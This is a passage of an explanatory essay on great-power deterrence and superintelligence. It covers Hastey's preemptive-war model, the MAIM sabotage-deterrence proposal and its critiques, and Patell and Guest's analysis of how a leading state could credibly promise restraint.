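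Hastey's model helps explain why a rival state might attack early. In an example with invented numbers, the rising state would win a war 60% of the time, a war would cost each side 0.2 of the territory's value, and a seizure would cost the rising state 0.05. The rising state therefore expects 0.4 from a war (0.6 − 0.2). If it can only fight or negotiate, the defender can offer it 0.4 and keep 0.6.

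If the rising state can also seize land, it can take much more. The defender expects only 0.2 from a war, so it will accept any seizure that leaves it at least that much. The rising state can therefore take 0.8, for a net gain of 0.75. To prevent the seizure, the defender must offer 0.75, which leaves it with 0.25. A defender that foresees this has more reason to fight early, while it is stronger. Hastey finds that peace becomes more likely when the rising state loses more by carrying out a seizure, because the defender then has to concede less.

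In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed turning this urge to attack early into a system of deterrence. They expected a superpower to threaten sabotage if a rival tried to gain an insurmountable lead through superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human abilities in nearly all cognitive tasks. The possible attacks range from secretly corrupting a training run to destroying a data centre. With the right stabilising measures, they argued, the threat alone could stop either side from trying. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defended the proposal after several months of debate.

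### Can rivals see enough to deter each other?

The threat works only if each government can tell when the other has gone too far. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that progress toward superintelligence is harder to observe than the proposal acknowledges. Events in 2026 support this objection. Even OpenAI was apparently slow to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own models, and a foreign government would usually know less than the developer.

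According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a red line for sabotage would have to be clear to other states, possible for them to monitor, and related to the activity they want to prevent. One possible line is training a model with a certain level of hacking ability. The paper adds that the main AI projects would have to be secure enough to keep their models from criminals and terrorists, yet open enough for rival governments to follow their progress and sabotage them. A developer that improved its security could upset this balance without meaning to.

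Even a visible red line helps only if an attack after someone crosses it can still prevent the danger. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies this assumption in an earlier proposal. Under that proposal, countries that had agreed to limit AI would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. For this to work, other governments would have to detect dangerous progress and stop it before anyone built AI smarter than humans.

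The main concern about sabotage in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) is the risk of escalation. Under the proposal, states would start with covert sabotage and cyberattacks and use missiles only as a last resort. But states will probably protect important AI projects better over time, perhaps with AI systems that find and fix security flaws. If sabotage and hacking stop working, only missiles are left. A government might then wrongly conclude that a rival was training its most advanced model in a particular data centre, attack it and risk a nuclear war. Threats of sabotage might also lead the rival to hide its work, which would make this mistake more likely.

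Deterrence also requires a state to believe that its rival considers advanced AI dangerous enough to attack over. If the state's leaders think the rival is bluffing, or have never taken superintelligence seriously, they may go ahead with developing it and provoke an attack they did not expect.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such deterrence could only be temporary. As chips and training methods improve, developers will need fewer large data centres, so rivals will have fewer obvious targets. They still don't reject the idea, because a delay could give researchers time to make AI safer and governments time to negotiate, and an open race to build powerful AI would carry its own risk of nuclear escalation. They can't say which risk is greater, and prefer international agreements that other countries can verify and enforce.

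### What a leading state could promise

The country that is ahead could also reduce the danger by giving its rivals less reason to attack. Patell and Guest examine whether the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, even if it became strong enough to do so. They see two main obstacles. The penalty for breaking the promise may look large today but trivial once the country has become far richer and stronger. Leaders also leave office or come to want different things once they have more power.

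Several familiar kinds of promise fail because an aggressive government would make them too. Private assurances are easy to give. Spending money to show good intentions does not help, because an aggressive government would gladly spend as much to avoid an early attack and would then be free to do what it wanted. The same is true of regular payments that continue whatever the government does.

A public promise is somewhat better, since breaking it would damage the country's reputation. In Patell and Guest's formal model, such a promise restrains an aggressive state only if breaking it would do the state at least as much harm as dominance would do it good. Damage to reputation alone is unlikely to be that harmful. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries would have less power to punish a dominant United States.

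Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining many modest measures. The government could appoint leaders with a record of restraint, keep up regular diplomacy, and have developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. Congress could demand a larger role in decisions to use force and more information about secret weapons programmes.

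A 2014 bill on consulting Congress covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected to last, more than a week. An attack by AI-controlled weapons might involve no soldiers and end in a day, so a law with the same terms might not cover it. New rules for AI weapons could themselves backfire, because rivals might take them as a sign that such weapons were on the way.

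Stronger promises would put something valuable at risk or remove the option to attack:

| Measure | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow | The United States keeps many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and uses them remotely. The host can seize or destroy them if it breaks its promise | The loss may be too small to matter, or the United States may take the chips back by force |
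| Active shields | Weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks | Either side might deceive the weapons, and the United States might keep or build others without the limit |
| Automatic degradation | An American first strike cuts the power to important military data centres | An enemy might fake the signal |

Patell and Guest call these mechanisms speculative and doubt that the United States would accept them today. A guarantee that American AI systems could not or would not help with such an attack would reassure rivals most, but developers can't yet make models refuse reliably. Rivals would also need to know that the United States was not hiding other powerful models. To check, they might have to track much of the country's computing power, so the guarantee has the same observation problem as the threat of sabotage.

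Patell and Guest think that even a combination of these measures would probably not fully reassure rivals who were certain that the United States would gain overwhelming power and that it wanted to use that power against them. They are more hopeful about rivals who are unsure of both. In that case, the promise would only have to make waiting seem safer than attacking, and it might need to last only until the rivals caught up.
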